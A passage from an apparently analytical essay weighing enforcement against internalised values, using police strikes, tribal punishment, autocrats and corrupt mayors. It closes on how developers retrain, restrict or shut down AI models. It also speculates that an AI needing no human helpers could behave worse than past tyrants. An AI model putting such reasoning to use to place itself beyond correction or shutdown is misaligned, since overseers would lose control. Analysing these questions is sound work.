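This difference is interesting because Brazilian courts were not much of a threat to murderers. Cardoso and Resende cite an official estimate that the authorities solve only about 5% of homicides. Officers on the street may have prevented killings mainly by being close enough to interrupt them. If so, these killers were held back by something nearer to containment than to fear of prison, and it required police who could stop a gunman on the spot.

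People in Brazil could still be punished during a police strike. Soldiers patrolled, a murderer might be arrested once the police returned, and the victim's friends could take revenge much sooner. We therefore can't tell from the figures what would happen if all enforcement disappeared. The strikes ended within days or weeks, too soon for people's values to change much, but also too soon for neighbours to organise a replacement for the police.

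### How gangs used the strikes

Mancha looked more closely at Fortaleza, the capital of Ceará, where two gangs had been fighting over the drug trade since 2016. In the four districts they contested, the 2020 strike raised homicides by 56% more than it did elsewhere in the area. Suspected criminals accounted for about 70% of these additional deaths.

Mancha explains the violence with a model in which each gang decides whether to keep its share of the territory or fight for all of it. Let $V$ be the value of the whole territory, $Q$ the gang's present share, $w$ its chance of winning and $L$ its losses in the fight. If the police intervene, which happens with probability $c$, the gang loses a further $K$. It attacks when

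$$wV - L - cK > Q.$$

Suppose the territory is worth 100 and each gang holds half. One gang has a 70% chance of winning a fight, would lose 10 in the fighting, and would lose another 40 if the police stepped in. With a 50% chance of police intervention, attacking is worth 70 − 10 − 20 = 40, less than the 50 the gang already has, so it doesn't attack. If a police strike cuts the chance of intervention to 10%, attacking is worth 70 − 10 − 4 = 56, so it does. Its rival can work this out too, and so has a reason to attack first. Neither gang can make a binding promise to wait until the police come back.

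During an earlier strike in Ceará, from 29 December 2011 to 7 January 2012, a single gang dominated the state's drug trade. Homicides rose less than in 2020, as the model predicts. But with only two strikes to compare, other changes over those eight years could also explain the difference.

The 70% figure describes the victims, and Mancha had no records of who killed them. It is also less striking given that at least 53% of all identified homicide victims in the data had criminal records by the broadest definition. Mancha identified the contested districts by where killings of people with records had increased, which partly accounts for the high share there. Other details still suggest gangs were involved. Across Brazil, the additional deaths during strikes were mostly shootings of men, often in the street. Killings at home did not clearly increase, though they might have if many people had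 used the strikes to settle family quarrels.

### Cases where crime did not rise

Police strikes in American cities had milder results. The sociologist Pfuhl compared burglary, theft, car theft and robbery before, during and after strikes in eleven cities in the late 1960s and 1970s, and found no consistent increase. Cardoso and Resende object that this 1983 study only described the figures and did not control for other changes. Even so, increases as large as Ceará's would have been hard to miss.

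Bachett suggests that policing matters most where crime is already high and other institutions are weak. The review also describes two Brazilian police strikes in 1997. In Pernambuco all street policing stopped and crime rose, while in Minas Gerais some officers kept answering emergency calls and order largely held. The researchers who compared the two states argued that people behave differently once they believe nobody will come if they call. On this view, a few police can deter a lot of crime, as long as the public expects them to turn up.

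Replacements who lack local ties may not keep up that expectation. In Boston in 1919, violence and looting broke out after the police went on strike. Bachett summarises a historical study which argues that the strike triggered the disorder but was not its root cause. Regular officers had informal understandings with the city's Irish gangs, and these lapsed when the authorities replaced the officers with middle- and upper-class volunteers. Boston therefore lost informal controls as well as formal ones.

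In December 2014 and January 2015, after a gunman murdered two officers in their patrol car, New York City police made far fewer stops and arrests for minor offences. Sullivan and O'Keeffe (2017), in *Evidence that curtailing proactive policing can reduce major crime*, found that complaints of burglary, serious assault and other major crimes fell. But Chalfin, Mitre-Becerril and Williams (2024), in *Does Proactive Policing Really Increase Major Crime?*, found that crime did not fall most in the neighbourhoods where police cut back most, and concluded that there was little evidence of a short-term change in either direction. Because officers stayed on duty and a burglar still risked meeting one, the slowdown tested the effect of enforcing minor laws less strictly and provides little evidence about life without police.

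Studies of increased policing support this reading. Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, in *Police Force Size and Civilian Race*, estimate that American cities prevent about one homicide for every ten officers they add. After a terrorist attack on a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires, the Argentine government posted guards at Jewish institutions, and car theft fell close to the guards but not beyond the protected area, according to research that Cardoso and Resende describe. The Niskanen Center's *Washington DC crime decline and its lessons for American policing* attributes a fall in crime of about 24% in Washington to the deployment of the National Guard.

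Floods and earthquakes can also leave a town without effective policing for days, yet sociologists who study disasters have long reported that most survivors share food, rescue strangers and leave damaged shops alone. Widespread looting does happen, as on the Caribbean island of St Croix after Hurricane Hugo in 1989, but researchers have generally treated it as the exception. This is encouraging evidence about ordinary people's motives, though survivors may also behave well because they badly need one another and neighbours remember who helped and who stole.

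### How many people took advantage

Even if a different person committed each of the roughly 205 additional killings in Ceará, those killers would number fewer than one per 40,000 residents. That fits the mild version of premise 2, in which upbringing works for nearly everyone and enforcement deals with the exceptions. It also fits the London and Dunedin crime records, where a small minority committed much of the crime. But murder is a poor test of the typical person's restraint, since few people want to kill anyone.

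Looting is a better test, because most people would like free goods. Cardoso and Resende think the rise in property crime during strikes may mean that people who were not criminals also took the opportunity to steal. Nobody counted the looters in Espírito Santo. If a hundred different people had looted each of the 300 shops, they would have made up less than 1% of the state's population of about 4 million. This doesn't prove the other 99% were honest, because many were probably too frightened to leave home, and some shops had owners or guards inside.

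Illegal parking was far more widespread. Diplomats from most countries did it, including many from countries with little corruption, and they did it more the longer they stayed. The contrast with murder suggests that how many people need enforcement depends on the offence. Most people may need some outside pressure to follow minor rules that inconvenience them every day, while very few need it to refrain from killing.

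Those few were still enough to nearly triple Ceará's homicides in a week. A society in which almost everyone has learned not to kill can become much more dangerous when it stops containing the rest. Good average behaviour is a poor guide to the harm that the worst members would do if they were free to act. For a learner that could never be contained, the chance of turning out like one of those worst members would be what matters.

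Everyone in these cases had also grown up with police and expected to live with them again. Ceará's gangs had even more reason to hurry because their opportunity would soon end. People who have never had police face a different problem, because they must keep order among themselves for generations, and they have had much longer to solve it.

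## Societies without police and the motives of those who punish

For most of human history, there were no police. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm gathered accounts of hunter-gatherers and tribal peoples around the world for the book *Hierarchy in the Forest*. Many of these societies have no chiefs, but Boehm did not think their members lacked ambition. When someone tries to dominate, the others band together to criticise and ridicule that person, then ostracise them, and sometimes kill them. According to a review in American Scientist, Boehm called this a "reverse dominance hierarchy" because the ordinary members jointly dominate anyone who tries to dominate them.

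### How small societies deal with offenders

Boehm's examples show what people sometimes do but not how often. For *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, Wiessner (2005) took notes on 308 conversations among the Ju/'hoansi, who live in the Kalahari in Botswana and Namibia, and counted how many included criticism or praise. Some of the conversations took place in 1974, when the Ju/'hoansi lived mainly by hunting and gathering, and the rest in 1996 and 1997, when they had settled in permanent villages. They criticised someone in 171 conversations and praised someone in only 22.

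About a fifth of the criticism took the form of mockery or mime. Most of the rest was mild or harsh complaint, and 2% led to violence. Ostracism was rare. One of the best hunters in the area, whom others believed guilty of incest, moved to the nearby hills with his family after prolonged slander. His close relatives kept visiting, and by 1996 he was a respected member of the community again. A woman who had relationships with men from neighbouring Bantu peoples left the area after harsh criticism and later died.

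Criticism rarely produced visible improvement. In 124 cases of punishment by a group, only 18 offenders changed their behaviour or said they would. But the count doesn't measure how many people behaved well to avoid being criticised themselves.

The Turkana, who herd livestock in northern Kenya, punish more severely. For *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, Mathew and Boyd (2011) interviewed 118 men and studied 88 recent raids on other peoples' herds. A raiding party has several hundred warriors, and most are not relatives or everyday companions. At least one man deserted in 43% of the raids, and at least one behaved like a coward in 45%. Members of their own community, rather than a central authority, may fine these men or tie them to a tree and beat them.

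*Norm violations and punishments across human societies* (Garfield and colleagues, 2023), a broader survey, used one ethnographic document on each of 131 societies to study punishment for adultery, rape, cowardice in war, and offences involving religion or food. Physical punishment appeared in 38% of the documents, fines and other material penalties in 35%, execution in 34% and damage to reputation in 25%. These figures are probably too low, because longer documents were more likely to mention each kind of punishment, and ethnographers may not record gossip.

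Execution was somewhat more common in societies with social classes than in egalitarian ones. Some of these executions may therefore have been powerful people killing their inferiors, which is the opposite of what Boehm described.

### One person against the rest of the camp

The anthropologist Richard Lee recorded how a Ju/'hoansi community killed /Twi, a man who had already killed other people but could not overpower the whole group. The men shot him with poisoned arrows, and after he died, men and women stabbed his body with spears so that they all shared responsibility.

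Ju/'hoansi who are merely influential also have to give way. In 1974 a respected leader, one of the few who owned cattle, faced repeated complaints that he was acting like a big shot and not sharing meat. He listened in silence, then said that one of his cows was behaving dangerously, slaughtered it and shared the meat widely. People whom the Ju/'hoansi considered strong were criticized about twice as much as average people, sometimes by people considered weak. *Evaluating social contract theory in the light of evolutionary social science* describes this kind of equality as an equilibrium in which other people's combined power keeps each person's competitive instincts in check.

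Resisting punishment by a group would not take very great power. When Ju/'hoansi groups criticised someone, an average of 7.2 adults took part in the conversation. Someone with the strength of ten adults and no need for anyone else's meat could have ignored most of these groups. Resisting a whole Turkana raiding party would take the strength of several hundred men. No human is that strong, so enough ordinary people acting together could always overpower one person. We therefore can't learn from the ethnographic record what would restrain someone they could not overpower.

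Enforcement can also fail when punishing people becomes too risky. Wiessner reports that Ju/'hoansi homicides rose enormously between 1993 and 2003, as alcohol and rapid social change made confrontations more dangerous. Offenders often faced few consequences because people who wanted to punish them were unwilling to take the risk.

### Who punishes those who fail to punish?

The people who punish offenders had an upbringing too. If they cared only about themselves, they would have little reason to help beat a deserter who might later take revenge.

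Suppose ten men each lose 1 unit by punishing a deserter, and this prevents future losses of 50 units, shared equally among a hundred men. The group gains 50 units and loses 10, but each punisher gains only 0.5 for the 1 he loses. A selfish man will therefore stay at home even if the punishment can't go ahead without him. Economists call him a second-order free rider because he benefits from other people's enforcement without contributing to it. The others could threaten to punish him too, but then someone has to carry out that threat, and someone else has to punish those who don't, and so on with no obvious end.

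The philosopher Francesco Guala doubts that the problem is as common in ordinary life as experiments suggest. In a 2012 article, he accepted that people pay to punish strangers in laboratory experiments such as public goods games, but argued that anthropologists had found little evidence of individuals making similar sacrifices to keep their societies cooperating. In small societies, people more often gossip, avoid the offender or organise a response together, which demands little of each person.

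The Ju/'hoansi records partly support Guala. Few complaints were about laziness, although every camp had capable people who produced far less than others. The usual penalty for low production was low regard and fewer chances to marry. Only 11 of the 124 group punishments had bad consequences for the punishers, such as tense relations or the loss of a camp member. A study of 444 offences among the Mentawai of Indonesia found no evidence that third parties punished anyone, though they often mediated. Fitouchi and Singh propose that fines and beatings in small societies serve mainly to restore cooperation between offender and victim, rather than to uphold group norms.

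*Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology* (Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues) gives evidence on the other side. The study coded 3,961 passages about 60 mostly non-industrial societies and found punishment by someone other than the victim in about 94% of them. The Copper Inuit of the Arctic, for example, chose an avenger after a killing. But a society needed only two confirmed passages to count, and the texts could not show what burden the punishers bore or why they punished. Most of the punishment was collective and had the community's approval. The survey shows that third-party punishment is widespread, but Guala may still be right that the burden on punishers is usually small. If so, the regress is easier to stop, because people need little motivation to join in a punishment such as mocking someone who shows off.

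Several models try to explain how people could sustain more costly punishment. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1992 model includes people who obey a rule, punish anyone who breaks it and treat failure to punish as another violation. The same principle then applies at every level of the regress. If punishing an offender costs $k$ and failing to do so brings a penalty of $S$, even a selfish person will punish when

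$$k < S.$$

Once nearly everyone behaves this way, offences are rare, so the system takes little effort to run. But it works only if enough people already follow the rule.

Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, studied attitudes toward punishment among the Turkana. Participants heard stories about a warrior who sees another man act cowardly on a raid. They disapproved of the warrior much more if he did nothing than if he punished the coward properly. They disapproved even more if he punished too harshly or punished an innocent man, and they tended to think it wrong to punish alone without consulting others.

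The Turkana therefore have norms about punishment itself, but Mathew heard of no actual case in which anyone punished a man for failing to punish. In decades of fieldwork among the Ju/'hoansi, Wiessner never saw one either. Only 43 of 128 group punishments there involved everyone present, and some people held back so that the offender would still have friends in the camp. Disapproval may be enough to keep the Turkana system going, but fear of formal punishment does not seem to motivate enforcers in either society.

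In a 2001 model by Joseph Henrich and Boyd, the regress ends because people tend to copy the majority. Suppose each person watches one neighbour, who breaks the rule in 5% of years, and punishing the neighbour lowers the person's payoff by 10. The duty to punish lowers it by 0.5 a year on average. If people neglect that duty 5% of the time, the duty to punish those who neglect it lowers the payoff by only 0.025 a year, and the next duty by 0.00125. At some level the loss is so small that even a weak tendency to copy the majority outweighs it. People then punish reliably at that level, which gives people a selfish reason to punish at the levels below. Copying the majority is a way of learning values, so in this model enforcement depends on value transmission.

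Other solutions rely more on self-interest. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) simulated punishers who punish only some of the time and whose targets cooperate more afterwards. Punishing could then benefit the punisher enough to spread through natural selection. In the experiment in *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), players could give their power to punish to someone else. Cooperative players who did not want to punish gave it to those who did, and their groups kept cooperating, while groups that could not transfer the power did not. A group may therefore need only a few willing enforcers, but it has to choose them well, because they will have more power than everyone else.

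Paying enforcers is a less promising solution. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that when third parties earned money by punishing, their targets contributed less to others. Alam and Rai argue that targets learn less from a profitable punishment about what the group considers right, because the punisher may simply want the money. Becker's formula leaves out the punisher's motives, which evidently affect how people respond.

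### Byrnes on the pride people take in following norms

Although Steven Byrnes doubted that childhood lessons usually last, he thinks nearly everyone really wants to follow norms. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he attributes this desire to an inborn drive called "Approval Reward". When two people are paying attention to each other and one seems pleased, the other's brain produces a reward. If the first seems upset, the other feels bad. The brain then extends this response to imagined people, so someone alone in a shop may feel proud of leaving the money because a friend would approve.

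In Byrnes's account, this happens thousands of times a day and makes people want to follow norms, and to shun or punish those who don't. It differs from an ordinary reward for good behaviour. If an owner secretly rewarded a robot whenever they saw it following rules, Byrnes thinks the robot would learn to want to be seen following them. A person with Approval Reward is also rewarded by their own thoughts about what others would think, which can work when nobody is watching. Byrnes believes the drive depends on small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, but this is a hypothesis.

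Byrnes estimates that about 99% of people have this kind of motivation, and that the rest are "sociopaths and similar". A society can therefore, with difficulty, arrange for 99% of its police officers, judges and soldiers to be honest and able to deal with the others. Without honest people, Byrnes thinks, no set of institutions would be stable. A homeowner who gets a burglar alarm must trust the installer, and whoever vouches for the installer. A society must also trust the people who count the votes and guard the weapons.

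This is a serious problem for the strong version of premise 2. If the typical judge were honest only out of fear, someone would have to frighten the judge. But the existence of willing enforcers doesn't prove that they have internalised the norms they enforce, because people can want others to obey rules that they don't want to obey themselves. A thief may be glad to see rival thieves in prison, and a shopkeeper who cheats on taxes may still call the police about a burglary.

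Byrnes gives no source for the 99% figure, though the Turkana raids seem to support it. If 300 men set out and each decides independently whether to desert, a 43% chance of at least one desertion means that each man deserts on only about 0.2% of raids. But the men know that their community may beat deserters, so fear could explain much of their loyalty.

Evidence from people who faced less risk of punishment is mixed. In the coin-toss experiments, about 23% of losers apparently lied for money, and diplomats from most countries left parking tickets unpaid when New York could not enforce them. If Byrnes meant that 99% of people obey norms whenever nobody can punish them, his figure is far too high. It is more plausible if he meant that 99% of people care about norms to some extent, but people who care may still give in to a large enough temptation.

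Approval Reward could also explain some of the bad behaviour. A diplomat whose colleagues all park illegally can do the same without losing their approval. In that case the drive makes people loyal to those they admire, whether or not those people respect the law. This makes the theory harder to test, because almost any conduct could win somebody's approval.

Byrnes's claim that institutions need honest people is easier to defend than the exact percentage. Suppose a court decides cases by majority vote and each judge is honest or dishonest independently of the others. The table gives the chance that dishonest judges control the decision.

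| Share of judges who are honest | One judge | Three judges | Fifteen judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.03% | Almost zero |
| 80% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 60% | 65% | 79% |

Adding judges makes the court safer if most of them are honest, but more dangerous if most are dishonest. Good institutions can therefore make up for many bad individuals, and having 80% honest judges may be plenty, but institutions cannot make a court honest when most of its judges are not. The calculation assumes that the judges don't influence or appoint one another; if they do, one corrupt judge may recruit the rest.

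Byrnes's own evidence is mostly anecdotal. Byrnes cites the failure of good constitutions to transform corrupt countries, and cryptocurrency organisations that try to avoid relying on trust but have accomplished little outside their own networks. Byrnes also describes a former boss as a high-functioning sociopath who became head of research at a major American university, which suggests that the honest majority does not catch everyone.

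If Byrnes is broadly right, fear is not the only reason most people behave well, which favours the mild version of premise 2. But Byrnes attributes good conduct to an inborn drive as well as to teaching, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's objection that upbringing works on children because of what they are born with. Byrnes expects future AI to lack this drive unless its designers deliberately add it.

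### Punishment can support almost any norm

Boyd and Richerson called their 1992 article *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. The words in brackets are important because, in their model, people obey a rule when they lose less by obeying it than by being punished for breaking it, whatever the rule does to the group.

In a hypothetical village, everyone must wear a heavy hat that causes 5 units of discomfort a week, and neighbours impose a penalty of 8 units on anyone who goes bareheaded. Everyone will wear the hat, even if it benefits nobody. If the villagers also punish anyone who fails to impose the penalty, the custom can last for generations, although they would all be better off without it. Approval Reward could also sustain such a custom, since Byrnes thinks nearly everyone can come to take pride in a norm whatever it requires.

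So enforcement alone cannot supply good values. It can support admirable norms against strong temptations, and Wiessner cites Boyd and Richerson to explain how the Ju/'hoansi maintain equality despite people's tendency to show off. But the Ju/'hoansi also drove out a woman for her relationships with outsiders. A child who learned that community's norms perfectly would learn to take part in both kinds of punishment.

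Competition between groups may eliminate some of the worst norms. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* reviews the theory that customs spread when they help the groups that practise them survive and grow. Competition would work against a custom that ruined its own community, but it could favour one that helped the community at its neighbours' expense. When Turkana men beat a deserter, they enforce courage, loyalty and fairness among themselves, but they also punish him for refusing to help steal another people's cattle.

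## Historical evidence on rulers and officials nobody could punish

A Ju/'hoansi camp could always gather enough people to overpower one man, but kings and dictators commanded armies, and many of them answered to no court or voter. Their conduct is the closest example in human history of how an agent acts when nobody can punish it. Studies that cover many rulers are better evidence than famous cases, because anyone can pick a Nero or a Marcus Aurelius to suit an argument.

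### Growth after a leader's death

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tested whether a country's economic growth depends on who leads it. They studied leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of those deaths has little to do with the economy, whereas voters and generals are more likely to remove a leader when the economy is doing badly. For the 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000 with enough economic data, they compared growth in the five years before the death with growth in the five years after.

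The variance of the changes in growth around these deaths (a measure of how widely the changes spread) was 31% larger than normal. If leaders made no difference, it would have been no larger than at other times. Jones and Olken estimate from this increase that replacing a leader with one who is a standard deviation better raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year.

The effect came from autocracies, where the estimate rose to 2.1 points. Deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among autocrats, the effect was particularly strong where there were no political parties, and much stronger without a legislature than with one. Suppose an autocracy would grow by 2% a year under an average ruler. After twenty years under a ruler one standard deviation above average, its economy would be more than twice as large as after twenty years under a ruler one standard deviation below.

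The British historian Lord Acton wrote that power tends to corrupt and that absolute power corrupts absolutely. If power steadily made rulers worse, a country should improve more after the death of a long-serving autocrat than after the death of one who had recently taken power. Jones and Olken found no such pattern in economic growth. But growth is a poor measure of corruption, since an honest ruler with bad ideas can ruin an economy and an economy can boom under a cruel ruler.

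The evidence that autocrats differ from one another is much better than the evidence about any particular autocrat. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) found that few individual leaders had a statistically significant effect on growth. Even a dramatic change in growth is therefore limited evidence about one leader. Mozambique's economy, for example, shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in 1986.

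### Clever and incapable monarchs

Most European monarchs inherited their thrones, so they are useful for studying how people use power they did not fight for. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) collected data on 339 monarchs in 13 states between the tenth and eighteenth centuries. They took their measure of ability from Frederick Adams Woods, an early twentieth-century biology lecturer who graded each ruler's intellect from historians' accounts. Woods judged 123 of the monarchs capable, 128 incapable and 88 neither. He excluded moral traits as far as he could.

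Woods also graded how well each state did, and he may have thought a king clever because the kingdom prospered. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore added two measures that do not depend on anyone's opinion of the ruler: changes in the state's territory and in its urban population during the reign.

They still had to rule out the possibility that prosperous states produced capable rulers, so they used rulers' inbreeding. Royal families married their relatives for centuries without knowing that it could harm their children's minds. Geneticists measure inbreeding by the chance that both of a person's copies of a gene come from the same ancestor, which is 6.25% for a child of first cousins and 25% for a child of siblings. The parents of Carlos II of Spain were uncle and niece, which alone would give 12.5%, but earlier marriages within the family raised his figure to about 25%. He did not talk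 until he was four or walk until he was eight, and Spain declined under him. Carlos III, at 3.9%, was a capable king under whom Spain flourished.

Across the whole sample, more inbred monarchs received lower grades for ability and their states did worse. To estimate the effect of ability, Ottinger and Voigtländer used only the differences in ability that inbreeding predicted, because the state's fortunes during the reign could not have caused those differences. A monarch one standard deviation more able expanded the state's territory by about 16% and its urban population by about 14%. The results were similar when they counted only the inbreeding that came from earlier generations, a check they needed because royal parents might have married relatives when their kingdom was already in trouble.

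They then scored how far parliaments and other institutions had limited royal power in the years before each reign began. Where the limits were weak, a one-standard-deviation increase in a monarch's ability led to about 14% more territory and 16% more urban population. Where the limits were substantial, ability made no detectable difference. In England, ability stopped mattering after 1600, as Parliament grew stronger. The estimate for constrained monarchs is less certain than the others because inbreeding predicts their ability less well, but a simpler comparison of inbred and less inbred monarchs gives the same pattern.

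Both studies therefore suggest that who holds power matters less when other people can check them. The monarchs are better evidence for this than the modern leaders. Democratic leaders might matter less than autocrats because voters keep electing similar people. Parliaments seldom chose the king, so they must have changed what he could do.

A parliament that restrains a foolish king can also hold back a brilliant one. These studies also don't measure whether a ruler was good. They count a king who conquered his neighbours' cities as a success, regardless of the harm to the neighbours. The results do show how much depends on the person in charge when nobody can overrule them. A ruler with bad values is therefore likely to do more harm when unconstrained.

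### Mayors in their last term

Theft from public funds is a more direct test of values than growth or conquest. Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so voters have much less power to punish a second-term mayor than a first-term one. In 2003 the federal government began choosing towns by lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used the audit reports on 496 towns to compare first-term and second-term mayors.

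First-term mayors, who could run again, stole 27% less than second-term mayors, who could not. The difference was about $55,000 in an average town. Second-term mayors had also won two elections, so they might have been better politicians or more practised at stealing. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared them with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, and separately with those who had as much political experience. The difference remained in both comparisons.

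Not facing re-election affected mayors' behavior much less than immunity affected diplomats' parking, probably because second-term mayors could still be punished in other ways. In towns with a local public prosecutor or local news media, first-term and second-term mayors behaved much alike. Auditors found at least one corrupt act in 79% of the towns, so the threat of losing an election was far from enough to keep mayors honest.

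Ferraz and Finan explain the result with a model in which some mayors are honest and others are corrupt, and voters cannot tell which is which. A corrupt mayor can steal now and lose the next election, or behave well and steal in the second term. Let $r$ be the amount on offer now, $m$ the amount the mayor expects to steal later, $E$ the pleasure of holding office and $\delta$ the weight the mayor gives to the future. The corrupt mayor behaves well when

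$$r < \delta(m + E).$$

If $m$ is 60, $E$ is 40 and $\delta$ is 0.8, the mayor will turn down any offer below 80 in the first term but accept any offer in the second.

A clean first term therefore tells voters little. Let $h$ be the share of new mayors who are honest and $q$ the chance that a corrupt one behaves well in the first term. The chance that a mayor with a clean record is honest is

$$\frac{h}{h + (1-h)q}.$$

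If half of new mayors are honest and the threat of punishment makes 80% of the corrupt ones behave, a clean record raises the chance that a mayor is honest only from 50% to 56%. If the threat makes just 20% of them behave, a clean record raises that chance to 83%. The better a sanction works, the less we can learn from good behaviour about what someone would do without it.

Later evidence makes the original estimate look less secure. Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025), in *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, used a language model to read 2,197 audit reports from 2003 to 2015. First-term mayors were 4.7 percentage points less likely to have any corruption in their reports, but the number of corrupt acts and the share of money involved showed no statistically significant difference. In towns where the previous mayor had narrowly won or lost, the differences were small and could have been due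 to chance.

The effect appeared in the 2003–2004 audits, almost vanished for mayors serving between 2005 and 2012, and then returned. Dahis and colleagues think prosecutions may be part of the reason. Mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to face prosecution than those elected in 2000, and the risk fell again for those elected in 2012. If courts were deterring mayors in both terms, no longer facing voters would have mattered less. This fits the view that one kind of enforcement can replace another. But there are few electoral terms to compare, and other changes in Brazilian politics could also explain the pattern, such as the rapid growth of the Workers' Party, which may have brought in less carefully chosen candidates.

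### Giving students power over one another

Mayors choose to run for office, so none of this shows what power would do to an ordinary person, but experimenters can assign power at random. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015), 162 Swiss business students became leaders who divided money with one or three followers. They could leave the default division alone, share more equally, or take 50 extra points for themselves, which cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and cost the followers 180.

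Among leaders with one follower and three options, 39% chose to enrich themselves at the group's expense. The share was 61% with three followers, 59% with a fourth option, and 78% with both.

In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked students what a responsible leader would do, and only about 3% chose the selfish option. The students then played, and some leaders received more followers and later the fourth option. Among leaders who had said that a responsible leader would not be selfish, 47% of those with little power kept to that standard throughout the later rounds, compared with 19% of those whose power grew. Leaders who scored higher on a questionnaire about honesty took less at first, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of added power.

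These results are weaker evidence for Acton than they sound, because the experiments changed more than power. When a leader took 50 points, a single follower lost 60, but three followers lost only 20 each, so the selfish choice may have seemed less cruel. The fourth option also tripled the temptation. Leaders with little power and leaders with a lot were equally anonymous and safe from punishment, so the experiments did not test what happens when sanctions disappear.

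Other experiments give mixed results. Many psychologists create a brief feeling of power, for instance by asking people to remember a time when they were in charge. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 48 papers covering 14,871 people and found that this feeling had no significant overall effect on helpfulness or generosity. The effect depended partly on whether other people could see the act. In one study from *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025), people who felt more powerful gave away more money anonymously.

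Participants may also guess what the researchers expect and act accordingly. *Power Manipulation Methods and Demand Effects* reports that feeling powerful made people take more risks only when their choices had no real consequences. Bendahan and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using real money and giving participants real control over others.

Power might also affect people differently. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) describes a review of more than 400 studies which found that power strengthens emotions and leaders' existing traits, so a generous person might become more generous with power and a greedy one greedier. This is hard to reconcile with the honest students who became more selfish, but it fits the large differences among autocrats better than the idea that power corrupts everyone.

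### Who gains absolute power, and who gives it up

A long list of murderous dictators doesn't prove that most people would behave terribly if nobody could stop them, because dictators are not a random sample of people with an ordinary upbringing. Suppose 1% of people are ruthless, and a ruthless person is fifty times as likely as anyone else to become a dictator. About a third of dictators would then be ruthless, even if power changed nobody's character. Jones and Olken found inconclusive evidence that autocrats who seized power in a coup affected economic growth more than those who came to power in other ways.

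Hereditary monarchs and randomly chosen students largely avoid this objection. But a prince grew up among servants and flatterers, expecting to rule, so his upbringing was unusual. The students had an ordinary upbringing, but those made leaders held power only briefly, and none earned more than about $98.

Some leaders gave up great power without being forced to. George Washington resigned command of the American army in 1783 and later left the presidency after two terms, although no law required it. The Roman general Sulla resigned as dictator after having large numbers of his opponents killed, so giving up power does not prove that a leader has good values. Washington might have met fierce resistance if he had tried to rule as a king. These anecdotes cannot show how common such restraint is.

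A snapshot of the world's rulers would make giving up power willingly look rarer than it is, because rulers who do so spend less time in office. If half of all rulers stepped down after five years and the other half held on for thirty, about 86% of those in office at any moment would be from the second group. Rulers who stay also have more time to do harm and become famous for it.

### What every ruler needs from other people

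Hobbes and Hart both stressed that even the strongest person is vulnerable to others. This is also true of dictators, who depend on other people to collect taxes, guard them and fight their battles. Of the 1,108 national leaders in Jones and Olken's data, assassins killed 28 and another 21 died in coups, or about one leader in 23. Many more lost power and survived. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* notes that coups are less likely when the economy is growing well, so even an autocrat has a selfish reason to avoid ruining the country.

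A ruler who faces no regular legal limits can still be punished. Charles I of England tried to rule without Parliament from 1629, and Ottinger and Voigtländer give him the lowest possible score for constraint in that period. But he still needed money, which he raised by reviving old taxes and feudal privileges. When he needed more for a war with the Scots, he had to summon Parliament again. Civil war followed, and his opponents beheaded him in 1649.

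Monarchs also needed heirs. Acharya and Lee, in *Path Dependence in European Development*, describe how a shortage of male heirs could set nobles, rival relatives and foreign powers fighting over the throne. Nobles who expected such a conflict might be less willing to help build a strong state. Kings often had their sons crowned during their own lifetimes to make the succession safer.

Rulers depend on helpers to carry out their plans and keep them in power. Jones and Olken found no effect of individual leaders in the poorest countries, and suggest that weak governments may leave leaders unable to change much, for good or ill. The worst rulers could do so much harm because thousands of officials and soldiers obeyed them.

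Depending on others' support does not always make rulers kinder. A dictator who fears a coup may murder rivals and let the army steal in return for its loyalty. An agent that feared nobody would have no need to do either. Some of these rulers' cruelty may therefore come from weakness, and an agent with total security could behave better than they did.

An AI could also behave much worse. Rulers have differed widely, which counts against the claim that absolute power corrupts everyone, but all of them ruled under some threat from their own followers. Nobody has observed human values in a person who needed no soldiers, officials or heirs, so the evidence doesn't cover an AI in that position. Even the most brutal tyrants had to keep enough of their subjects alive to grow food, pay taxes and fight. Noosphere89 feared that people would lose this protection once AI did their work.

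## AI systems: the sanctions that exist and behaviour without them

Current AI systems still depend on people. They run on computers that companies own and can switch off, and the companies that trained them can usually change them. People can therefore still catch and contain many AI failures, although the methods differ from those that work on humans.

### Measures against the model and against the company

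A developer whose model misbehaves can retrain it, which changes the numerical weights that produce its behaviour. The developer can also restrict the model, for instance by cutting off its internet access, withdraw it from customers, or shut it down. A model has no money to pay a fine, so courts and regulators fine the company or let victims sue the company.

| Measure | Acts on | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
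| Retraining | Model | Correction |
| Restriction of tools or access | Model | Partial removal |
| Withdrawal from customers | Model and company | Removal of the model, deterrence of the company through lost sales |
| Shutdown | Model | Removal |
| Fine | Company | Deterrence |
| Lawsuit | Company | Deterrence, and compensation for victims |

For now, these measures mainly deter the company, which can respond by restraining the model. They do little to deter the model itself, because a penalty deters only an agent that expects it and acts to avoid it. An AI agent given an afternoon's task has usually finished long before anyone decides to retrain the model, and the retrained version may have no record of what the earlier one did. Nerantzi and Sartor's argument that an AI can treat sanctions as disadvantages may fit later systems that plan over months.

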